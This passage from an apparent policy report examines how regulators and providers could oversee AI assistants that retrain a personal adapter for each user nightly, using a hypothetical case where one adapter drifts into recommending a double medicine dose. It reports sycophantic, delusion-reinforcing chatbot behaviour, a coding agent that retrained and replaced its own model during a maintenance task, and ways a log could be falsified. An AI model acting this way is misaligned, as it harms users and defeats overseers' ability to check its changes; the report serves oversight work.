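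A regulator can forbid products to learn once they are in use. China has this rule for medical devices, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The algorithm must give the same result for the same input, and if new training data changes performance by a statistically significant amount, the company has to submit the device again. The other option is to approve changes before they happen, as the FDA does.

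### The FDA's change control plan

In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without applying again. The plan is optional. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

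- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), which summarizes the August 2025 edition of the guidance, gives some of the FDA's examples. A company could retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, or extend a tool for examining skin lesions to more smartphones. It could not add a claim that the monitor predicts something new, or turn the skin tool, which is made for clinicians, into one for patients.

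*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in each subgroup of patients.

### When a change falls outside the plan

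Before releasing a change, the company has to check that the plan lists it and that it was made exactly as the protocol requires. If both are true, the company records the change and releases it. If the plan does not list the change, the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices apply, and these often require a new application. If the plan lists the change but the new version missed a pass mark or was made using a different method, the company will very likely need a new application too.

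If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded." Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop the sales. The company does not have to use its plan, but it generally cannot change the plan without a new application.

FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plan is also tied to one version of the device. A company that makes a significant change outside the plan has to apply for the modified device and have its plan authorized again. For a provider of personal adapters, replacing the shared model would probably count as such a change unless the plan covered it.

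### Automatic changes and changes for one patient

Nightly personal adapters differ from the Fibresolve update in that software makes each change without a person reviewing it, and every user gets a different one. The FDA's categories cover both differences, since a plan must state whether changes are automatic or manual, and whether they are the same on all devices or local, meaning specific to one clinic or even one patient. The plan should also state how often updates are expected, from yearly to continuous. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the August 2025 edition keeps all these options.

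The FDA is more cautious about automatic changes. It says it will consider them, notes that they add complexity, and suggests that companies limit how far these updates can go. For local changes, it wants the company to explain which local conditions justify treating one site or patient differently.

So the guidance does not rule out nightly adapters, but it is hard to see how some of its recommendations would apply to them. The FDA wants the company to produce and keep, for every modification, the evidence that it would otherwise have submitted. If each adapter is a modification, the provider in the medicine case would need 3.65 billion sets of evidence a year. If "retrain every night within these limits" is a single modification, the provider would need one set, plus the results of its automatic checks. Only the second reading is workable, but the FDA also recommends a limited number of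 specific changes that the company can verify, and a plan to train the model on whatever each user says in chats is not very specific.

Probably very few authorized devices, if any, retrain their model on individual patients, though nobody seems to have published a count. Some insulin pumps adjust their doses to one person's readings, but the method of adjustment stays fixed. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorization. According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by June 2026 appears to use generative AI.

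Few companies use change control plans even for ordinary updates. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of those plans, the FDA's databases listed all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the company would tell users about changes.

Other regulators are adopting the idea. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators had settled on much the same three parts in August 2026. The forum also requires changes to stay within the original intended use.

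### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in many medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, before they go on sale and again after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

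Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already decided on them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed that description must be.

For personal adapters, the level of detail in the provider's documentation matters a lot. Suppose a provider documents only that it retrains each user's adapter every night, and one adapter then starts recommending double doses. The provider had foreseen the retraining but not the result. Article 43(4) covers changes to both the system and its performance, so the exemption arguably would not apply to that adapter. If a regulator decided that foreseeing the retraining was enough, almost anything an adapter might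 learn would be exempt.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises a related objection to change control plans, which the EU has proposed adding to its separate law on medical devices. The plans cover only changes that a company can anticipate when it applies, and companies with innovative AI often can't anticipate theirs. A provider of personal adapters can describe its procedure exactly but is much less able to predict what the procedure will produce for each person.

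Article 15(4) adds a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its later operation. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The medicine case contains such a loop, because the night after the assistant gives the bad advice, the provider trains the next adapter on it. It is unclear whether "biased" covers an answer that is simply dangerous. Leaving the assistant's medical replies out of the training data would break the most direct part of the loop, though the user's messages would still reflect earlier advice.

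None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is not obvious whether nightly retraining would end that exemption.

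### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and these have applied since August 2025. A company that builds personal adapters on somebody else's model needs to know whether it has become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative test based on computing power. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if

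compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the most powerful models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold has to meet a provider's duties only for its own modification, for example by documenting the new training data.

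A single personal adapter is nowhere near the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word-piece. If the 8-billion-weight model in the medicine case learned from 15 trillion word-pieces, that took

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If one night's training for one user processes a million word-pieces, it takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, a five-millionth of the threshold. But the company trains 10 million adapters a night, which together take 4.8 × 10²³, twice the threshold. The answer therefore depends on whether the compute for separate adapters adds up, and the test, which compares one modification with one original model, does not fit this case well.

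Compute is also a poor measure of danger here, because training on the 100 harmful examples that overcame the models' refusals in the earlier experiments takes very little of it. The threshold helps decide who has to write the documentation, but a company below it should not conclude that its changes are minor.

### Colorado's new rule

Colorado's 2024 AI law had an exemption much like the EU's. Learning after release did not count as a substantial modification if the company had foreseen it in an initial impact assessment and documented it. The state has since replaced that law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which has no such exemption. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

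The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, loans, housing or health care. It does not require anyone to approve changes, but developers must notify the businesses that use their systems of any "material update". This includes new model weights that the developer knows, or should know, are likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs. Developers must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years.

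Under the old law, the developer of a hiring tool that retrains itself for each recruiter could have documented the retraining in advance so that each round would not count as a modification. The new law seems to require a notice for any round that is likely to change how the tool ranks candidates. The developer can use public release notes if it alerts each customer to them, but it would still have to work out which of its many updates require notice.

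### A plan for the medicine case

The provider in the medicine case might not have to file a plan anywhere. The FDA regulates software as a device only if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and a general assistant that refers dose questions to a pharmacist probably does not qualify. The assistant is probably not high-risk under the AI Act for the same reason. Colorado's law excludes chat systems that give consumers information, provided nobody markets them for the decisions the law covers and their terms of use forbid using them for those decisions.

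A plan would still be useful as a commitment that outsiders could check, and the provider would need something like it to sell a medical version. The short draft below is based on the tests described earlier, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted changes | Nightly retraining may change tone, length, vocabulary and the choice of examples. Each adapter has rank 8 and stays within a fixed distance of the shared model. |
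| Forbidden changes | Retraining may not change advice about medicines or remove the referral to a doctor or pharmacist. The provider may not train on conversations about health. It may not change the shared model, the training settings or the tests without a new approval. |
| Acceptance test for each adapter | The adapter gives no dangerous reply to 100 medical questions, some of them about the user's own medicines. |
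| Acceptance test for the procedure | Every month, the provider tests adapters for 3,000 new users drawn at random and 3,000 who distrust doctors and take a medicine. None gives a dangerous reply. |
| Stop conditions for one user | If an adapter fails, the provider keeps the previous one in use. If that one fails too, the user gets the shared model. |
| Stop conditions for everyone | If the monthly test fails, if more than 120,000 adapters fail in one night, or if the provider confirms that a reply injured someone, it stops all retraining. The shared model answers medical questions until the provider has found and fixed the cause. |

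The limit of 120,000 flagged adapters is based on the error rates assumed for the nightly check. At those rates, the check would flag about 109,400 adapters on an ordinary night, and chance would move that number by no more than about a thousand. A rise to 120,000 would therefore mean that something had changed, possibly the judge rather than the adapters.

The ban on training on health conversations might not be enough, because people also complain about doctors while talking about work or family, and an adapter could learn from those complaints. So the plan also includes testing the answers.

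The monthly test is strict. If only 1 in 10,000 users had a variant that would fail it, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain at least one such variant about 26% of the time, and the chance of at least one stop over twelve months would be about 97%. The provider would probably ask for a rule that allows one failure, which would make stops rarer but weaken the limit on how many users could be affected. Either rule could be reasonable, but a regulator has good reason to insist on settling the choice beforehand, because once a test has failed, the provider has a strong incentive to argue that one failure doesn't count.

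### Approving a procedure without seeing the variant

An obvious objection is that the regulator approves a training method and some tests but never examines the adapter that produces the advice. Months later, a user could double a dose on advice from an adapter that did not exist at the time of approval. If injured, that user could fairly complain that nobody had approved the adapter.

Regulators can answer that they already oversee mass-produced goods this way. A drug regulator approves a factory's process and quality tests but doesn't inspect each pill. Most pills are never tested individually, while the plan above requires the provider to test every adapter before release.

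I find this comparison only partly convincing, or rather, it works for the average user and fails for the unusual one.

Testing a sample of adapters is weaker evidence about the rest than testing a sample of pills, because a factory tries to make its pills identical, while adapters are meant to differ. The dangerous adapters probably belong to people with particular histories. Sampling the group most at risk helps, but even if every sampled adapter passes, there may still be some bad variants, and the results won't show whose they are. The nightly test examines each person's adapter, but it will usually miss one that gives dangerous advice only rarely.

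A better reply is to limit what the unexamined part can do. Under the draft plan, the shared model answers medical questions in an emergency, and the provider could make that arrangement permanent. For any question about medicines, it would switch off the adapter and leave out the memory, except for a list of prescriptions that the user has confirmed. The regulator could then test the shared model and the classifier that recognizes medical questions, which are the two components that matter most and are the same for everyone.

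The classifier would make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 users have bad variants and each asks ten relevant questions a year. If the classifier misses 1% of those questions, the bad variants would answer 1,000 a year instead of 100,000. It might well miss remarks like the one in the medicine case, where the user only mentioned that a medicine did not seem to be working. People with long experience of an illness would also lose personalization on the subject where they may want it most.

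This approach works for medicines because questions about doses can be recognized by their subject. It would do much less about users becoming unhealthily dependent on the assistant, since that could develop through any conversation and through the changes in tone that the plan permits. For such harms, a regulator that approved the procedure in advance would have to rely mostly on samples and on what the provider notices later.

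## Noticing harms that only one user sees

After release, a provider usually learns about a fault because it affects many people. Complaints pile up, ratings fall, and an engineer who tries the product sees the same problem. The medicine case would produce none of these signs, because only the person who got the dangerous answer had the variant that gave it.

### Why the totals look normal

Suppose each of the 10 million users asks ten questions about medicines a year, or 100 million in all. If a fault in the shared model produces dangerous advice once in 100,000 questions, users will get about 1,000 dangerous answers a year. Every variant has the fault, so the provider can find it by questioning any of them for long enough. Now suppose a single variant also gives dangerous advice on half of its user's ten questions. That adds five dangerous answers to the yearly total, which raises the overall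 rate by 0.000005 percentage points, and tests of the other 9,999,999 variants would not reveal this fault.

Other users can't confirm the fault either. A friend who asks the same question will get an answer from a different variant, and a different answer might only mean that the two people have told their assistants different things. The change is also gradual. In the medicine case, the assistant went from careful to careless over about 180 small updates, so the user never saw a sudden change.

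The user may also like the change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that users recognize, but they may be high when the AI has told a user a comforting falsehood.

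Some harms also can't be found by looking at one reply at a time. A slur is offensive wherever it appears, and a filter can block it. But Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that a user's mention of depressive thoughts can mean one thing in a single session and another as part of a trend over many sessions. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly warns that single-prompt tests cannot detect gradual deterioration.

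Averages can also hide how a conversation changes. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found that assistants for older adults drifted from their intended role in about 10% of replies overall, but in sessions on physical wellness the share rose from 3% at the start to 38% around two thirds of the way through. In the medicine case, a filter might have caught the final answer but not the six months of growing agreement that led to it.

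### Three assumptions behind audits

Hannah Cha (2026) argues that audits of AI systems assume three things about harm: that someone can specify it outside real use, that it is uniform within groups of users, and that it does not change over time. All three assumptions are doubtful for personal variants, though the evidence against some is stronger than against others.

The first assumption holds for harms that anyone could list in advance, such as an assistant telling someone to double a prescribed dose, but not for harms that nobody has thought of. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, read the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm and listed 28 behaviours by users and chatbots. One was a chatbot telling the user that other people admired them, which few testers would have listed beforehand. Moore, Mock and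 colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, later turned 16 of these behaviours into an automatic test. Testers may therefore need evidence from real use to discover a harm, but they need it much less to test for that harm afterwards.

The second assumption matters because auditors often compare groups, such as men and women, and treat a group's average as typical of its members. Jain and colleagues found individual differences even among the 38 students in their study. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred political views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The models' political explanations leaned further towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views. Results also differed between the characters in PS-Bench. But neither study compared many people within one demographic group, so it is still unclear how much members differ from their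 group's average.

The evidence against the third assumption is stronger. The DelusionEval test gives a model part of a real conversation and scores its next reply. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. However, adding 100 messages had no clear effect on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

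Users also change. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier sessions, or one with a summary of an intake survey. How competent people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. The study lasted only five days and did not change any weights, but the result suggests that someone could come to rely heavily on an assistant that has not changed. Comparing tonight's adapter with last night's would not reveal this reliance.

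Cha adds that deeper personalization does not solve the problem, because an assistant can know a user well and still harm them. In the medicine case, the assistant had learned a great deal about the user, including how much they disliked being sent to a doctor. More data of that kind would have made it better at pleasing them.

Personal data can also protect people. The Family Online Safety Institute's *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* (2026) describes systems that would recognize a pattern of isolation or distress and prompt a young user to disconnect or reflect. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested something similar by scoring the delusional language in a user's messages. When the chatbot's replies took the current score into account, that language escalated much less. Cha's claim is therefore convincing for systems that learn what a user likes, but too strong for systems that monitor a known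 risk. Someone still has to decide which risk to monitor, so the problem with the first assumption remains.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented failure to notice this kind of behaviour involved a shared model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to all users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

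OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

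OpenAI said it had seen cases in which a user's memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The studies of memory described earlier came later and found that memory increased sycophancy on average in most of the models they tested, so OpenAI's statement is now outdated.

The fault in this episode was in everyone's model, so the episode does not show that a provider would miss a fault in one person's variant. Being shared also made the fault much easier to notice and fix. OpenAI could compare behaviour before and after the release, and it had feedback from a very large number of people. Within about two days it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full return to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If one adapter had become just as sycophantic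 over six months, the provider would have had no release date to compare against and no complaints from other users, and the adapter's own user might have been giving it good ratings.

### User reports

The easiest way to find a harm is to let people report it. This works for sudden or obvious harms, including ones no tester thought of, but someone has to recognize the problem. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which people had acted on false beliefs the AI had validated, most of those people still held the beliefs. So a provider should also take reports from relatives, doctors and pharmacists. In the medicine case, a doctor treating the overdose might well be the first person to ask where the advice came from.

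Many companies rank complaints by how many people make them. For personal variants, that would put faults that affect only one user last. It would be safer to rank complaints by severity and have someone investigate even a single credible report of serious injury, even if the shared model answers the same question well.

To investigate a reported harm, staff have to read private conversations, and if a relative made the report, the user may never have agreed to that. The provider can limit the intrusion by asking the user first and opening only the reported chat. But if the cause lies in months of other chats, staff may not learn much from that one.

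### Comparing a variant with the shared model

A provider can also put the same question to a user's variant and to the shared model without memory, then have an automatic judge check for important differences. In the medicine case, the variant would recommend doubling the dose, while the shared model would probably refer the user to a pharmacist. Because the shared model provides the comparison, the provider would not need a second user to confirm the fault.

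If the provider does this for real questions as they arrive, it doesn't have to guess what each user might ask. At the computing price used in the earlier estimate for nightly tests, generating a second reply to all 100 million medical questions would cost only about $24,000 a year, plus the cost of judging the replies. The provider can also prevent the harm if it waits for the comparison before sending the answer. The method depends on recognizing which remarks are medical questions.

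The comparison misses any fault that both versions share. It also becomes less reliable in long conversations, because the shared model has to be given the current conversation to interpret the question, and if that conversation is full of bad advice, the shared model may give similar advice. Many differences between the versions are harmless or wanted, so the judge has to assess whether each difference is dangerous.

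The loss of privacy is moderate. No person has to read anything unless the judge raises an alarm, but the provider processes sensitive questions a second time and may record the results. If the adapter is on a phone, the phone could make the comparison itself and send back only the alarms.

### Alerts on slow change

*ContextEcho* (2026) measures gradual change. It saves the state of a long coding-assistant session at 12 points, asks each saved copy 25 test questions, and compares the answers. Average drift varied widely across 23 models, from −0.15 to +0.83 points on a scale of 0 to 3. A provider could test a personal variant the same way over months.

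Suppose the share of questions on which a variant agrees with a user's mistake rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 180 nights, or a sixth of a percentage point per night. With 100 questions a night, chance can move the difference between two nights by about 12 points, so comparing one night with the next would not reveal the trend. A month of 30 nights gives 3,000 answers, which reduces that margin to about 2 points when two months are compared. The monthly rise of 5 points would stand out, unless random variation from retraining was large enough to obscure it.

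Such an alert detects gradual changes on the subjects its questions cover, but it misses a variant that was bad from the start. It intrudes little on the user's privacy, because the provider questions a copy of the variant and does not have to read the user's messages.

Alerts based on the user's own messages can catch changes in the person, but they are far more intrusive because the provider would be keeping a running estimate of someone's mental state, possibly without their knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such automatic scores are only weak approximations of psychological traits unless researchers validate them properly.

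False alarms are a problem here too. In the study of 19 users, Moore and colleagues had a language model flag messages that expressed violent or suicidal thoughts, then reviewed each flagged message. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts and 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts. These users had already reported serious harm. Real cases are much rarer among ordinary users, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

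### Donated conversations

People who have been harmed can give researchers their chat logs, which show how a harmful conversation developed. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people contain 391,562 messages. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases.

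These figures describe a small group of people who had reported harm, many of them recruited through a support group. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how common such conversations are. It is also weak evidence that the chatbots caused the delusions, since people who are becoming ill may seek out long conversations. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link, and notes that the scale of the problem is unclear.

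Donated logs become more useful when researchers test other models on them. The table gives the share of replies showing each kind of behaviour in DelusionEval, which draws on 18 people's logs. At least 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
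| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, so newer models can reduce the problem, though Moore and colleagues found that newer models were not always better. GPT-4o also did much better in the new test than in the original chats, partly because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. They suggest that the original chats may also have included memory, instructions or a different version of the model, none of which appears in a transcript. A donated log from a user with a personal adapter would also lack the adapter.

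The privacy risk is high, even when the donor agrees. Software removed names and other identifiers from the logs, then eight researchers checked the selected excerpts by hand. They judged that longer stretches of conversation could not be reliably anonymized and did not release them, which seriously limits the study of harms that take months to develop. Donors may also reveal a lot about relatives and friends who never agreed to take part.

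### Access for researchers

Outside researchers can't easily test a product as its users experience it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations between a simulated user and two versions of ChatGPT, held both in the chat window and through the API, which software developers use. With GPT-4o, negative behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat window. With GPT-5, it was somewhat worse in the chat window. When the researchers tested the same API connection two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. They used temporary chats, so the study did not cover versions adapted to individual users.

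Companies have better data. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with a tool that summarises chats without showing them to researchers. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of them. For privacy reasons they examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell how many people were affected or follow anyone from one chat to the next. This method could miss a harm that develops across many chats.

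Wang and colleagues want companies to explain how personalization works and to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution. Moore and colleagues ask for anonymized data on harmful events, including borderline cases. Synthetic profiles protect privacy better, but they may well leave out the unusual histories that matter most for finding harms only one user sees. A provider could instead run researchers' questions on copies of users' adapted models and return only the scores. This would show how harm varies between users, but researchers could not check the conversations behind a strange result.

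### Duties to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes the death of "a person" or serious harm to "a person's health", whether the system caused it directly or indirectly. One such case is therefore enough to require a report, and the provider does not have to find a second case or show that other variants have the same fault.

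A provider might argue that the adapter worked as designed, since it had learned from the user's chats. That argument looks weak because, according to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance lists unexpected behaviour among its examples of an incident or malfunction.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and the duty will probably have little practical effect before then. The assistant in the medicine case is probably not high-risk anyway.

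Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make providers less reluctant to file one. The shared model in the medicine case is probably too small to count as a systemic-risk model, so this duty would not apply either.

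The injury in the medicine case is thus serious enough to report, but the assistant probably is not covered by either duty. Even a provider with a duty to report must first learn of the injury. The European Commission says that Article 73 aims to detect risks early, but the first sign of a problem with a personal variant may be a patient in hospital whose doctor has no reason to ask about an AI assistant.

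## Recording the state of each personal model

By the time a doctor or relative reports the injury in the medicine case, the nightly job may have replaced the adapter several times. The provider can find out what was running when the assistant gave the advice only if it saved a record at the time.

### What a record has to contain

The table lists each item a provider needs to record for every reply, and the question nobody could answer later if that item were missing. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is, and a seed fixes the random choices, as it does in training.

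| Item | Question that becomes unanswerable without it |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier of the shared model | Which model was the adapter running on, and do other users still have it? |
| Identifier of the adapter | Was this last night's adapter, or an older one restored by a rollback? |
| Hash of each | Is the file now stored under that name the one that ran? |
| Memory contents | Did the input include the line about avoiding clinics? |
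| Instructions | Was the rule about referring dose questions in force? |
| Filters and their verdicts | Did a filter miss the advice, or was it switched off? |
| Sampling settings and seed | Was this the variant's usual answer or an unlucky draw? |
| Software version | Could a bug in the program that runs the model have changed the reply? |
| Time | Which adapter was in service, and what had changed just before? |
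| Input | What did the user ask, and did they mention a doctor's instructions? |
| Output | Did the assistant recommend a double dose, or did the user misread it? |

A name like "current adapter" refers to a different file every night, so the record also needs a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Investigators cannot rebuild a file from its hash, so if the provider keeps the hash but loses the adapter, they can only check copies that turn up elsewhere.

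The provider should save the whole memory store as well as the lines that went into the input. If the store contained a warning about the user's kidneys and the system did not retrieve it, investigators could not tell from the input alone that the warning existed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised, and that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss these breakdowns. In the medicine case, even a complete technical record would not show whether the user had also spoken to a pharmacist, so investigators would have to ask the user.

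### A hash chain with three entries

The provider writes the log and may later have a reason to change it. A tamper-evident log does not prevent changes, but it lets other people detect them. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(contents of entry n ‖ hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word such as "GENESIS". The example below uses invented hashes of four characters instead of the 64 that real ones would have.

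| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 June, 02:00: adapter 180 goes into service | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 June, 19:42: adapter 180 answers a question about a medicine | 7c1e | b250 |
| 3 | 4 June, 02:00: adapter 181 replaces adapter 180 | b250 | 49ad |

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to name adapter 179 instead.

1. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 03f8, which does not match the stored b250.
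2. To hide this, the employee replaces b250 with 03f8 in entry 2. But entry 3 still gives b250 as the previous hash, so the auditor finds a mismatch there.
3. The employee corrects entry 3 as well and recomputes its hash, which changes from 49ad to d617. The chain is now consistent again.

So someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it, and the auditor will notice only if they have an independent copy of 49ad. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, since the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

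The provider therefore has to regularly give the latest hash to someone it does not control. Each night, a provider with 10 million users could pair the latest hashes of all their chains, hash each pair, repeat until one hash remains, and publish it. A user could later prove that their chain was included by supplying about 24 other hashes, because 24 rounds of pairing cover up to 16.8 million chains.

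### Two designs for logging model changes

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that combines technical events with human decisions. Training, testing and release programs write entries automatically. People add approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements (about a data licence, for example), each with a named owner and a reason. An investigator could then find out what changed and who allowed it.

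Nobody approves individual adapters in the medicine case, so if the provider followed this proposal literally, the "approval" field would be empty on most nights. The provider could instead record one approval for each version of the adaptation procedure and refer to it in every nightly entry. It would also need to add fields for the user and the adapter, because the proposed core fields identify only the model, the dataset and the deployment.

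Ojewale and colleagues also built a small program to demonstrate the idea. For each exchange with a model, it records hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. This protects privacy, but a hash can only confirm a transcript that someone still has. If the user deleted the chat, the hash can't be used to recover the advice. The researchers describe the extra computation as modest but did not measure it. They also write that recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this works only if the auditor already knows the final hash.

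Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did measure the overhead in *AuditableLLM*, and their design suits personal adapters better. Each log entry can identify the customer whose request or data led to the update, either openly or by a code that only authorized people can link to the customer. It also includes a hash of the change in the adapter's weights since the previous entry. Hashing the complete adapter too would be better for personal adapters, because checking a hash of the change requires both the old and new adapters.

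In one test, a rank-8 adapter for a model with 1 billion weights was trained on film ratings, with one log entry written per training step. Logging added 3.4 seconds, or 5.7%, to a 1,000-step run that otherwise took about 60 seconds. Nearly all of the added time was spent computing hashes. Accuracy was 55.2% with logging and 55.4% without. An entry took up 611 bytes, and checking 1,000 entries took 0.04 seconds.

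Recording should still take little time and storage with a larger shared model, since the program hashes only the adapter. A provider could also write one entry per user each night instead of one per step. For 10 million users, the entries would take up about 6 gigabytes a night, and one computer could check them in about seven minutes.

The checking program caught every change in 20 trials each of deleting, reordering and corrupting entries. This result was expected from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the program works. However, the published checking procedure would accept a log with its last few entries missing. Li and colleagues also assume that the provider trains its models honestly and might only tamper with the log afterwards. They suggest trusted timestamps or secure hardware to protect against a dishonest provider, which could invent a consistent history from the start.

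Weight changes need their own log entries because they can happen without anyone ordering them. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), the security company Irregular found that a coding agent given a routine maintenance task sometimes retrained and replaced the model that both it and the application it was fixing used. The system that loads adapters should write an entry whenever a file's hash changes, even if no training job has been reported.

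### Storing 10 million adapters a night

Logs are small, but adapters are not. The earlier estimate of 8 megabytes per adapter assumed that both adapted matrices in each layer were 4,096 square. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of weights as the model in the medicine case, one of the two usual matrices is narrower, at 4,096 by 1,024. A rank-8 adapter then has

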